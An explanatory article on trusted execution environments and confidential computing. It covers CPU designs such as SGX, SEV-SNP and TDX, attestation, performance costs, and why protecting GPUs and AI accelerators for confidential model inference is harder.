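# Trusted execution environments for machine-learning accelerators: why securing GPUs and new AI chips costs more than securing CPUs

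## What is a trusted execution environment?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs software out of reach of the machine's owner and can prove to a remote user what that software is. Processor makers have sold TEEs in ordinary server chips for years; graphics processors (GPUs) and other machine-learning chips got them later. Protecting data this way is usually called confidential computing, and the standard definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) says that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside a TEE, and cannot alter the code. Outsiders here are the host's operating system, its administrators and the hardware's owner. The definition therefore treats the owner as a possible attacker,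 whereas traditional computer security trusts the owner.

A company that has trained a language model may rent a server to run it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, are the company's main asset, and anyone who copies them has the model. Users' prompts contain source code, contracts and medical questions. The company wants to hide both the weights and the prompts from the server's owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this situation with a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, none of whom wants to have to trust the others. The provider wants to host the service while assuring both customers that it cannot see the weights or the data.

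### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

The company can encrypt the weights on disk (data at rest) and prompts as they cross the network (data in transit). Both protections are old and reliable, but neither protects data in use. To answer a prompt, the processor multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, which requires the unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, would avoid the problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. So the weights and the prompt have to sit unencrypted in some memory, at least briefly.

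On a rented server, several parties can normally read that memory. One is whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) explains that the hypervisor manages the virtual machines' memory and can therefore read it. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory to a file with a command. Someone standing at the machine can bypass the software and tap the wires between processor and memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds another customer on the same server, since a customer who breaks out of one virtual machine may gain the administrator's powers over the rest.

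Prompts can be exposed even when the provider is honest, because an intruder who breaks into its systems gains the provider's access. A contractual promise not to store prompts does little to protect them from an intruder who reads them as they arrive. In November 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) described a test for the security company Dragos that planted fake secrets in two million prompts to see whether anyone used them. It found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored settings that were supposed to stop providers from keeping data. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many model providers, then cut off three of them.

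### Isolation and memory encryption

A TEE starts with isolation. Circuits in the processor check every memory access and block any outside access to the TEE's memory, even by the hypervisor. The barrier has to be in hardware because software running beneath a software barrier can always undo it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a protective module in an operating system's kernel, which another kernel module could switch off. The processor also disables debugging features inside the TEE, since they could be used to pause a program and inspect its variables. In today's clouds, the protected region is often a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still starts it, schedules it and allocates its memory, but cannot see inside it.

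Isolation controls only requests that pass through the processor. Most of a server's memory sits on separate chips, so an attacker can bypass isolation by probing the wires that connect them to the processor. To protect against this, an encryption engine next to the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back, using a key that stays in the hardware and that no software can read. The attacker then sees the data only as ciphertext, but can still see which addresses the program accesses and when, as Gloria Z notes. Indirect leaks like this, through timing, power use or memory traffic, are called side channels, and the Consortium concedes that its confidentiality guarantee assumes there are none that an attacker can exploit.

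### Measurement

Isolation and encryption protect whatever program is loaded into the TEE, even a malicious one. For example, the provider could load a version of the company's software altered to copy every prompt to a log. The company therefore needs evidence of what the TEE contains.

A server starts in stages. Firmware, the low-level software on a chip's own control processors, loads a bootloader; the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel; the kernel starts the application. During a measured boot, each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. The chip folds each fingerprint into a register, according to a rule of this form:

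new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing.

A simplified version of the hash could multiply the old value by 37, add the fingerprint of the new stage, and keep the last three digits. If someone alters the bootloader, its fingerprint might change from 087 to 088.

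| Stage | Fingerprint | Running value | Running value with the altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 087 (altered: 088) | 331 | 332 |
| Kernel | 655 | 902 | 939 |
| Model server | 290 | 664 | 033 |

The kernel and the model server are the same in both columns, yet the final values are 664 and 033. Anyone who knows that the approved software gives 664 can tell that something differs. An attacker could defeat the toy rule by also swapping in a kernel with fingerprint 618, which brings the value back to 902 and hides the change. The scheme depends on using a real hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find a compensating stage.

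Measurement records the altered bootloader but doesn't stop it from running, and the record is useful only if someone checks the final value. Many machines also use secure boot, a separate mechanism that blocks any stage without a valid signature. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL* that a TEE's usual measurement captures memory at deployment, so it cannot by itself show how a long training run was carried out.

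### Attestation and the root of trust

A dishonest host could report a measurement of 664 no matter what it had loaded. Attestation addresses this by having the chip sign its measurements. During manufacture, the chip maker builds a unique secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. The secret key and the hardware around it form the root of trust, which every later proof depends on. To check a machine, a verifier (a program or service acting for the customer) sends it a random number. The chip returns a report containing its measurements and the random number, signed with a key that can be traced back to the factory key. The verifier follows the certificates up to the chip maker and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so that an old report cannot be reused. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the results that approved versions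 should produce.

Attestation lets the company with the rented server control which machines can decrypt its model's weights. The weights are stored encrypted on the provider's disk and can't be used without the key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a design in which a key server checks a machine's attestation and releases the key only if the machine passes. Attestation can also protect prompts. The report can include an encryption key that belongs to the TEE, which a user's software can use to encrypt a prompt so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

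A TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a bug could break the protection. On an ordinary rented server, this includes the provider's hypervisor and host operating system. With a TEE, it includes, in theory, only the chip, the chip's firmware and the software inside the TEE. In practice, ANSSI found that cloud providers often place their own startup firmware inside customers' confidential virtual machines, and that as of October 2025 no cloud offering let a customer verify the whole startup chain, from the first instruction to the application.

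### Where the protection ends

Availability is outside the bargain. The owner can pull the plug, and the Consortium excludes such attacks from its threat model.

A TEE also does not ensure that the software inside it is secure. Attestation identifies a program but does not show whether it leaks data. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, on a server belonging to the cloud company NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched users' requests there, including those in confidential mode. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reports that the flaw was in code inside the TEE and that NEAR AI's configuration had never set the password that should have guarded the vulnerable function. Checking the software's measurement would not have prevented the attack,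 because the flawed version was the approved one. Miller also identifies one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped as Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

Users must also trust the chip maker, because anyone with copies of the secret keys could sign a valid report for a machine with no protection at all. ANSSI extends this concern to anyone in the supply chain who can obtain the keys and to any power strong enough to coerce a supplier, and notes that confidential computing assumes these parties are honest. That assumption is probably acceptable to a company worried about a curious cloud administrator, but it may not be to a government worried about the state where the chip maker is based.

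The sources disagree about physical attacks. The Consortium aims to defend against basic ones, such as tapping a bus or extracting the contents of chilled memory chips, and excludes only long or invasive work with tools like electron microscopes. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they commit to preventing. RAND's guide to AI security, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a digital-asset custodian's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which neither of the other documents supports. ANSSI's account is the safest basis for choosing a provider, because it reflects what vendors commit to. The agency advises anyone who regards the provider as potentially hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and recommends it to everyone else as one more layer of defence. The Consortium's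 stated goal is to make attacks by the owner uneconomic, and it does not claim absolute security.

### GPUs and AI chips

The description so far applies to a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system. A CPU has relatively few powerful cores, each able to run arbitrary code with many unpredictable branches. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Specialised AI chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), give up more flexibility to devote much of their area to fixed grids of multipliers. Both GPUs and specialised AI chips are called accelerators. In a data centre, an accelerator is usually a separate device with its own memory and firmware, and driver software on the CPU controls it.

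The CPU's memory controller does not manage the accelerator's separate memory, so its access checks and encryption engine do not protect data there. But the weights and prompts must be sent to that memory because the model runs on the accelerator. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in February 2026, examined 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that 42 rely on a CPU's TEE. The survey dates formal research on accelerator TEEs to 2018 and traces CPU TEEs back to 2004.

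### Three kinds of cost

The claim that accelerators cost more to secure than CPUs may be true for only some kinds of cost.

The design cost of a TEE covers the encryption engines, access checks and root of trust built into the chip, and the engineers who test them. The maker pays it before selling any chips, and mistakes can be permanent. The Consortium notes that replacing an outdated cipher is possible in firmware but generally impractical in hardware.

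Running cost is the speed that whoever rents or owns the machine loses while protection is on. It trades off against design cost: a maker can spend more on the chip to build a fast encryption engine into every data path, or save that money by leaving encryption to software, which slows customers more.

Keeping attestation current is an ongoing cost. When a maker fixes a flaw in firmware, the fixed version has a new measurement. Someone must publish a new reference value, and every verifier must adopt it and start refusing the old version, or an attacker could keep exploiting the flaw. A customer who would rather not trust the published value has to audit the source code, compile it and compare the result. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that, for TEE software in general, this takes more time and expertise than most users have. The customer must repeat the work for each update to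 each component they want to check.

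## Why are these environments well established on CPUs?

CPU makers have worked on TEEs for about twenty years. Their early designs protected a small amount of specially written software, while current designs protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary software.

### From one process to a whole machine

Arm introduced TrustZone, the first CPU TEE in Wang and colleagues' history, in 2004. It splits a processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a small amount of separate software. Phones use the secure world for jobs such as checking fingerprints. The device's maker decides what runs there, so TrustZone helps a company protect its own product but does little for a customer renting someone else's server.

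Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) were a better fit for that customer. SGX brought TEEs to mass-market processors in 2015, according to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022). A program sets aside a protected region, called an enclave, inside its own process. Even the operating system cannot read the enclave, so the trusted computing base can be very small. But code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, and developers had to split their programs and rewrite the protected part. Runtime layers such as Gramine and Scone later reduced this work, though *An Experimental Evaluation of TEE technology Evolution* (2024) notes that they enlarged the trusted computing base again.

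Memory was also scarce. SGX reserved 128 MB, of which applications could use about 93.5 MB, according to *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019). A small language model with eight billion weights of one byte each needs about eighty times that usable amount.

AMD chose to protect entire virtual machines, and needed four attempts to do it properly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes all four. Secure Memory Encryption encrypted memory with one key for the whole server, which helped against stolen memory modules but not against software on the host. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) gave each virtual machine its own key. The hypervisor could still read a virtual machine's registers whenever that machine paused, so SEV-ES encrypted those too. SEV-SNP, the current version, stops the hypervisor from tampering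 with memory it cannot read.

Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). According to *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024), AMD manages keys on a small separate processor within the CPU chip, whereas Intel runs a trusted program, the TDX module, on the main cores in a mode the hypervisor cannot access. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Misono and colleagues dated SEV-SNP to 2021 and TDX to 2023. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects whole virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. CCA has been in use for less time, and *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) treats only TDX and SEV-SNP as mature enough for production.

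### How SEV-SNP protects a page of memory

A server allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 KB. Each virtual machine numbers its own pages, and the hypervisor keeps the tables that translate those numbers into physical locations. Suppose the hypervisor assigns a confidential virtual machine's page 7 to physical page 52.

Before the virtual machine starts, AMD's secure processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. The hypervisor then runs an instruction that assigns memory to the virtual machine, for example physical page 52 as the virtual machine's page 7. The hardware records this in the Reverse Map Table, where each physical page has an entry listing its owner, the page number the owner should see, and a bit showing whether the owner has accepted the page. Assigning a page always sets that bit to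 0, and only the virtual machine can set it to 1, by running an acceptance instruction.

The virtual machine can now write to page 7. The data stays unencrypted in the caches inside the processor chip. When the data moves to the memory modules, the memory controller encrypts it with the virtual machine's key. The controller selects that key using a tag that the hardware attaches to each memory access. The encryption also mixes in the physical address, so an attacker gains nothing by copying a block of ciphertext to another location.

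If the hypervisor reads physical page 52, it gets ciphertext, and newer AMD chips can withhold even that. If it tries to write there, the hardware checks the Reverse Map Table and blocks the write. A malicious hypervisor could instead leave page 52 alone and redirect the virtual machine to a different page:

| Action | Page 7 leads to | Accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor assigns physical page 52 | 52 | 0 | Virtual machine cannot use the page yet |
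| Virtual machine accepts it | 52 | 1 | Reads and writes work |
| Hypervisor assigns physical page 90 and redirects page 7 to it | 90 | 0 | Next access raises an exception |

Since the virtual machine had already accepted page 7, the exception means the hypervisor has switched the physical page behind it. Asad and colleagues say the virtual machine should then shut down. If it accepted page 7 again, both physical pages would count as valid and the hypervisor could switch between them at will.

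The table takes up only 1/256 of memory, because it stores a 16-byte entry for each 4,096-byte page. A server with 1 TB of memory needs a 4 GB table.

### Giving up the tree

The original SGX was designed to withstand an attacker who physically controls the memory modules. This is harder because encryption alone does not stop such an attacker from recording a block of ciphertext and putting it back later, which is called a replay attack. For example, a program might store the number of password attempts a user has left. The attacker records the block when it holds a 3, makes two wrong guesses, and restores the old block. The block decrypts correctly, so the program again allows three attempts.

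SGX detected replays with counters, as *SecScale* (2024) explains. Every protected block had a counter that went up with each write, and an authentication code, which is a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. In simplified form:

code = MAC(key, address ‖ counter ‖ ciphertext)

Here MAC is the function that computes the code. If the counter was 5 when the attacker recorded the block and is now 7, the old code no longer matches. The attacker could also restore the old counter, so SGX arranged the counters in a tree in which each level protected the one below. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where the attacker could not change it.

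The tree kept protected memory small. Each added level multiplied the protected memory by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). Growing from 128 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 4,096 (8 × 8 × 8 × 8), would therefore take four more levels. Each level can add a memory access when its counters are not already on the chip. SGX also used about 32 MB of its 128 MB for counters and codes, and at the same ratio, 512 GB of protected memory would lose 128 GB. The 2019 study of memory protection found that even the small tree could make random memory access up to ten times slower.

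For servers, Intel dropped the tree and switched to plain memory encryption, which adds only a small delay to each access. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) reports that protected memory rose to 512 GB. Intel replaced the tree's protection against software attacks with checks that add less overhead. One spare bit in the memory's error-correction storage marks data that an enclave wrote, so the processor can detect if other software has overwritten it. At startup, firmware also checks that no two protected addresses lead to the same physical location.

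Intel did not replace the protection against hardware attacks. Its own comparison of the two versions shows that the server version lacks integrity and replay protection against an attacker with physical access. The data stays confidential only if the attacker sees each piece of ciphertext once and cannot watch it change.

The virtual-machine designs reflect much the same choice. SEV-SNP's table records who owns a page but not what it contains, so an attacker can restore old ciphertext through the memory wires without changing the table. TDX keeps an authentication code for each 64-byte line of memory, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. The code reveals altered data, but without the tree of counters, old data still passes the check if its old code is restored with it. Misono and colleagues list such rollbacks among the attacks that confidential virtual machines do not protect against, and researchers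 have since demonstrated practical physical attacks on current products.

This was a good trade for customers worried about a cloud administrator attacking through software, because protected memory can now grow with the server. It also affects any comparison with accelerators, since today's CPU TEEs are cheap partly because their makers stopped defending against some physical attacks.

### What protection costs in speed

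Misono and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in December 2024. They compared confidential virtual machines with normal ones on the same two servers, one with a fourth-generation AMD EPYC processor and one with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, and used no GPUs. Intel supplied the Xeon server and approved the results for publication.

| Test | Cost under SEV-SNP | Cost under TDX |
|---|---|---|
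| Memory benchmarks, average | 7.29% | 4.06% |
| BERT language model on the largest virtual machine | 16% | 18% |
| The same, with idle processors kept awake | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Network throughput under heavy load | 21% | 60% |
| First use of 32 GB of memory | 59% longer | 92% longer |
| Startup with 64 GB of memory | 102% to 231% longer | 394% longer |

The memory benchmarks come closest to measuring the overhead of encryption and access checks. Most of the larger slowdowns have other causes. When one thread of the BERT model waits for another, its virtual processor goes to sleep and passes control to the hypervisor. Operations that pass control this way took on average 240% longer under SEV-SNP than in a normal virtual machine, and 472% longer under TDX. The BERT test on TDX triggered about 99,000 calls to the hypervisor every second. Keeping idle processors awake avoids most of the delay,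 but they then always appear fully busy to the host. In the worst case, a scientific benchmark with many such pauses took 431% longer under TDX.

Almost all of the loss in network throughput, by contrast, comes from copying data. A network card cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine copies the data through a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), an area of unprotected memory that both can reach. Misono and colleagues isolated the effect of copying by making normal virtual machines use the same kind of buffer, and throughput fell by 19% on the AMD server and 57% on the Intel one.

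Consistent with earlier measurements, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found an average overhead of 0.77% for a program with almost no input or output running under SEV-SNP. On a CPU, the overhead of protection therefore ranges from under 1% to several percent while work stays in the processor and its memory, but it can be much higher when data moves to a device or threads repeatedly go to sleep.

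### How widely companies use them

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that TEEs have "broad adoption on CPUs", which is true of what customers can buy. The 2026 paper on academic replication lists SEV-SNP on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, and TDX on Azure and Google Cloud. But AWS offers SEV-SNP on only three families of machine (M6a, C6a and R6a), according to its *Amazon EC2* page.

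Cloud customers pay modest prices for these environments. AWS adds 10% to the standard hourly rate for SEV-SNP on a shared server but charges nothing extra when the customer rents the whole server, so the surcharge probably does not reflect the cost of the chip. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* (January 2025 version) listed $2.008 a month for each virtual processor under SEV-SNP, plus a charge for memory. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) complain that the large clouds charge a premium and offer too little capacity, but several of these researchers work for Manifold Labs, which sells a competing service.

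Use lags behind availability. In a survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) combines these figures to report that 75% are "adopting" the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell confidential computing, commissioned the survey. The production figure is more informative, but it does not separate CPUs from GPUs.

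Other assessments are more cautious. ABI Research's *Hardware-Defined Security* calls adoption "still nascent" and revenue modest through 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 market size of $13.33 billion quoted in *Confidential computing*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* draws on interviews with more than 40 professionals and sorts them into optimists, realists and sceptics. The largest group was the realists, who had tried the technology and rated its readiness as medium. Blockchains are an exception, since trusted computing now helps to build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026).

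So CPU TEEs are well established as a product that anyone can rent, but most companies do not yet run production work in them.

### Why CPUs got this far

The best-supported explanation is that confidential virtual machines did not require customers to write new code. SGX reached the market six years before SEV-SNP, with a smaller trusted computing base and, in its original form, better protection against physical attack, but cloud users did not adopt it widely. Misono and colleagues attribute this largely to the burden on programmers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, also blame limited compatibility and slow performance. Scarce memory must have put off some customers too, but the server version of SGX fixed that in 2021, and the industry still moved to virtual machines.

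This convenience weakens security. A confidential virtual machine contains a full operating system, which adds millions of lines of code to the trusted computing base. Schambach and colleagues also point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage applications, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Some researchers are now trying to bring back the small enclave, as in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

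AMD, Intel and the developers of Linux had to write new code for the hypervisor, the startup firmware and the operating-system kernels on both sides of the barrier. Customers did not have to do this work themselves because these few suppliers did it once for everybody. Cyberus Technology reports that kernel support is still maturing.

Stable instruction sets made that possible. Intel replaced all of SGX's memory protection when it moved from desktop to server chips, but it aimed to keep the programming interface the same so that an enclave written for one would run on the other. SEV-SNP's new instructions are for the hypervisor and the guest's system software, and applications keep using the ordinary ones. But AMD did change the lower-level interface for managing virtual machines between SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and hypervisor developers had to adapt.

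The small number of CPU makers helped less than one might expect. A cloud provider can cover most of its servers by supporting AMD and Intel, but their designs differ in how they manage pages, communicate with the hypervisor and sign attestation reports. Misono and colleagues needed a separate patched set of host software for each in their 2024 tests. Having few makers also cannot explain why CPUs are ahead of accelerators, since NVIDIA alone supplies most data-centre GPUs.

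CPUs plausibly have an advantage because they sell in large volumes, which spreads the cost of designing a TEE over more chips. A hypothetical TEE that cost $100 million to design would add $10 to each of ten million chips but $1,000 to each of 100,000. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made a version of this argument, saying that ordinary hardware is fairly cheap to use for most machine learning because it already exists, while building enclaves into specialised accelerators has significant up-front costs. The argument is hard to test because AMD and Intel do not publish their design costs. Their technical documents do show that both companies reuse a lot of existing technology, so only part of each new TEE's hardware had to be designed from scratch. SEV-SNP relies on the encryption engine that AMD built for Secure Memory Encryption. TDX and the server version of SGX both use Intel's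 general-purpose memory encryption, and an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestation reports.

Designing these environments also costs less on CPUs because the chip controls its own memory. In an AMD CPU, the cores, caches, memory controller and secure processor are all in one package from one maker. Every memory access passes through circuits where AMD can check it and encrypt the data, without relying on another company's device.

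SGX was harder to provide on servers with more than one CPU, and Johnson and colleagues describe what Intel had to add. Each CPU had its own secret keys, so Intel needed a new set of keys for the whole server and a registration service to certify each combination of chips. The link between the CPUs ran over exposed wires, so Intel put an encryption engine at each end. The CPUs also had to compare their memory configurations at every restart, and the server would not enable SGX if the configurations didn't match. Intel needed these additions even though the chips were of the same kind and from the same company. An ordinary GPU is outside the protected boundary, and like a network card it has to exchange data with a confidential virtual machine through a staging buffer.

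## Why can a CPU's protection not simply be stretched over a GPU?

A network card only has to pass on a confidential virtual machine's data, so it can leave the data encrypted, but a GPU has to compute on it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must therefore end up unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The CPU's protection does not cover that memory, so the GPU needs its own keys and its own barrier around whatever it decrypts.

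### A link the owner can tap

PCIe connects the GPU to the CPU in most servers, and anyone who can open the machine can attach a probe to it and read or alter the traffic, so both ends have to encrypt. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how to do this with a GPU that has no encryption hardware. The trusted software on the CPU first sends the GPU a small decryption program and gets back a hash of what arrived, which shows whether it was changed on the way. The software then encrypts the data with a fresh key and places the ciphertext in a staging buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory, where the decryption program verifies it and overwrites it with the plaintext.

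Copying 64 MB this way took 177 milliseconds, half of it spent on decryption because the GPU had no instructions for the cipher. An ordinary copy took 11 milliseconds. Newer equipment only narrows the gap. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured a peak of 2.20 GB per second for encrypted round trips between a CPU and an AMD GPU, compared with 10.63 GB per second without encryption. The bottleneck was encryption on a single CPU core. A chipmaker can ease it by adding encryption engines to the chip, which reduces the slowdown but makes the chip more expensive to design.

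A slow link matters less when the GPU does more arithmetic on each byte it receives. Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, tested this with 11,264 × 11,264 matrices. With encrypted transfers, adding two matrices took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1. Multiplying them took 47.8 seconds instead of 44.9, an increase of only 6%. Both programs move the same amount of data, but multiplication does thousands of times more arithmetic on it.

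The staging buffer also adds work. In *ACAI*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues count three copies and two software encryption or decryption steps for each transfer. Their design for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture cuts this to one copy and no software encryption, because the accelerator can access part of a realm's memory directly and hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic.

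Direct access is risky because a device's requests bypass the CPU's usual memory checks and go through a separate unit. The untrusted hypervisor normally writes that unit's tables, so a malicious one could edit them to let another customer's device read the realm's memory. In ACAI, Arm's trusted management software prevents this by keeping the device's tables consistent with the CPU's, so that each page of the shared region belongs to one realm and one device.

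Sridhara and colleagues estimate that ACAI adds an average overhead of 43.5% for a GPU and 12.1% for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. No processor with Arm's new architecture was available, so the estimates come from a simulator and a board with an older Arm processor. ACAI secures only the CPU's side and requires an accelerator that already has a TEE, so a GPU's maker must still build protection into the GPU.

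### Memory that is expensive to protect

After decryption, the weights sit in the GPU's memory, which can hold 80 GB or more. The strictest CPU designs encrypt memory and also store an authentication code and a counter for each 64-byte block. If a GPU with 80 GB of memory stored an 8-byte code for every block, the codes would take up one eighth of the memory, or 10 GB. An 8-byte counter for every block would take up another 10 GB. The total is a quarter of the memory, the same share used for this data in the original SGX.

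| Stored for each 64-byte block | Memory used | Time to read 60 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 GB | 20 ms |
| Authentication code | 10 GB | 22.5 ms |
| Authentication code and counter | 20 GB | 25 ms |

The extra reading time may be a bigger problem than the lost space. A language model answering a single user must read nearly all its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so memory bandwidth limits its speed. In this example, each token would take 12.5% longer with codes and 25% longer with codes and counters. This assumes that the GPU fetches every code and counter from memory, and ignores the tree that would protect the counters.

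A GPU maker could instead encrypt the memory without the counters, as today's server CPUs do. That would need little extra space, but the encryption engines would have to handle several times the memory bandwidth of a server CPU.

Larger blocks are another way to save space. Wang and colleagues note that a CPU accesses memory 64 bytes at a time, whereas accelerators often read kilobytes or megabytes at once. With 64-byte blocks, a 1 MB read covers 16,384 blocks and brings in 256 KB of codes and counters. A single code for the whole megabyte would take 8 bytes. Large blocks suit chips that process neural networks in large, regular tiles. But GPU programs also make small, scattered accesses, and a program that changed 32 bytes would force the GPU to process the whole megabyte again to update its code. Researchers have therefore proposed GPU designs that mix block sizes, which makes the hardware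 more complicated.

If the CPU and the accelerator use different block sizes, they must also re-encrypt data each time it crosses between them. Wang and colleagues simulated this for language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights on a neural processing unit, a chip specialised for neural networks. The exchanges between the two chips added 40% to 45% to the time spent generating text. This is a rough guide at best, because the simulation assumed a fixed delay for each encryption step and included the overhead of staging buffers.

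Access checks are also awkward to transfer to a GPU. SGX checks who owns a page when the processor translates a program's address into a physical one. Volos and colleagues rejected this approach for GPUs because even small delays in address translation would leave much of the chip idle.

One design avoids the overhead of memory encryption by relying on the GPU's physical packaging to protect unencrypted memory. The wires between a CPU and its memory modules run across the circuit board, where an attacker can reach them. Server GPUs instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit inside the same sealed package as the processor and connect to it through very fine wiring on a piece of silicon. To tap that wiring, an attacker would have to open the package without destroying it. If nobody can do that, plaintext in HBM is about as safe as plaintext in a CPU's caches, and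 the designer doesn't have to change the GPU's cores or memory controller.

This makes a GPU with HBM easier to protect than a CPU in one important respect. But this advantage depends on a narrow assumption about physical attacks, that the attacker can tap the server's main memory and the PCIe link but cannot enter the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the package, because they consider them difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Volos and colleagues set aside the possibility that the company assembling the package hides a malicious chip between the processor and the memory.

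The argument does not extend to GPUs with GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board. Wang and colleagues list probing as a threat to such memory. Volos and colleagues used an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black for their prototype, and Mai and colleagues used an AMD RX 6900 XT. Both cards have GDDR memory, so the two groups' assumption about sealed packages would not hold on either.

### A device that the host controls

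Encrypting the link does not protect data from the software that manages the GPU. The driver runs on the host and controls the GPU by writing to registers that appear in the CPU's address space. It assigns physical pages to each program's data and fills in the GPU's page tables. On a CPU with SEV-SNP, the hypervisor manages memory in a similar way, but the hardware checks its mappings against the Reverse Map Table. An ordinary GPU has no equivalent check, so a malicious driver can map a customer's page into an attacker's program, or read unencrypted data in the GPU's memory from the host.

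Graviton, a design by Volos and colleagues, puts the missing checks in the GPU's command processor, which takes commands from the driver and passes them to the engines that copy data or run programs. The driver still chooses where to put data, but it can no longer edit the page tables itself and must send a request to the command processor instead.

Suppose the driver assigns physical page 300 to a customer's program. Graviton's command processor confirms the page is free, records its owner and locks it. It also returns an authenticated summary that lets the customer's software confirm the page is in protected memory. If the driver later tries to map page 300 into someone else's program, the command fails. To release the page, the customer's software wipes it and authorises the change with a code computed from a secret key. The ownership records take 8 bytes for each 4 KB page, or 12 MB on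 a GPU with 6 GB of memory. That is about 0.2%, half the share that AMD's table uses. Graviton also gives the GPU its own root of trust so it can sign attestation reports.

The command processors in commercial GPUs are not programmable, so Volos and colleagues had to emulate the new commands. They translated each one into a series of existing commands that interrupted the CPU, where software carried out the checks. Programs ran 17% to 33% slower than without protection. The 17% figure, for a small image-recognition network, assumes that commands are decrypted by a hardware engine that did not exist. Without that engine, training the network took 53% longer, mainly because it launches many short GPU programs and each launch needs its own encrypted command. The researchers also never ran the CPU side inside SGX, which was part of the design. Their results are good evidence that the approach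 can work, but they don't reliably predict the speed of a finished product.

Jang and colleagues took the opposite approach with HIX, which leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the CPU and its PCIe hardware. HIX moves the essential parts of the driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave, which becomes the only software allowed to use the GPU's registers. The CPU's memory-management unit enforces this rule. The PCIe root complex, which routes traffic from the CPU to its devices, also freezes its routing settings once the enclave is ready, so that the operating system can't redirect commands to a fake device.

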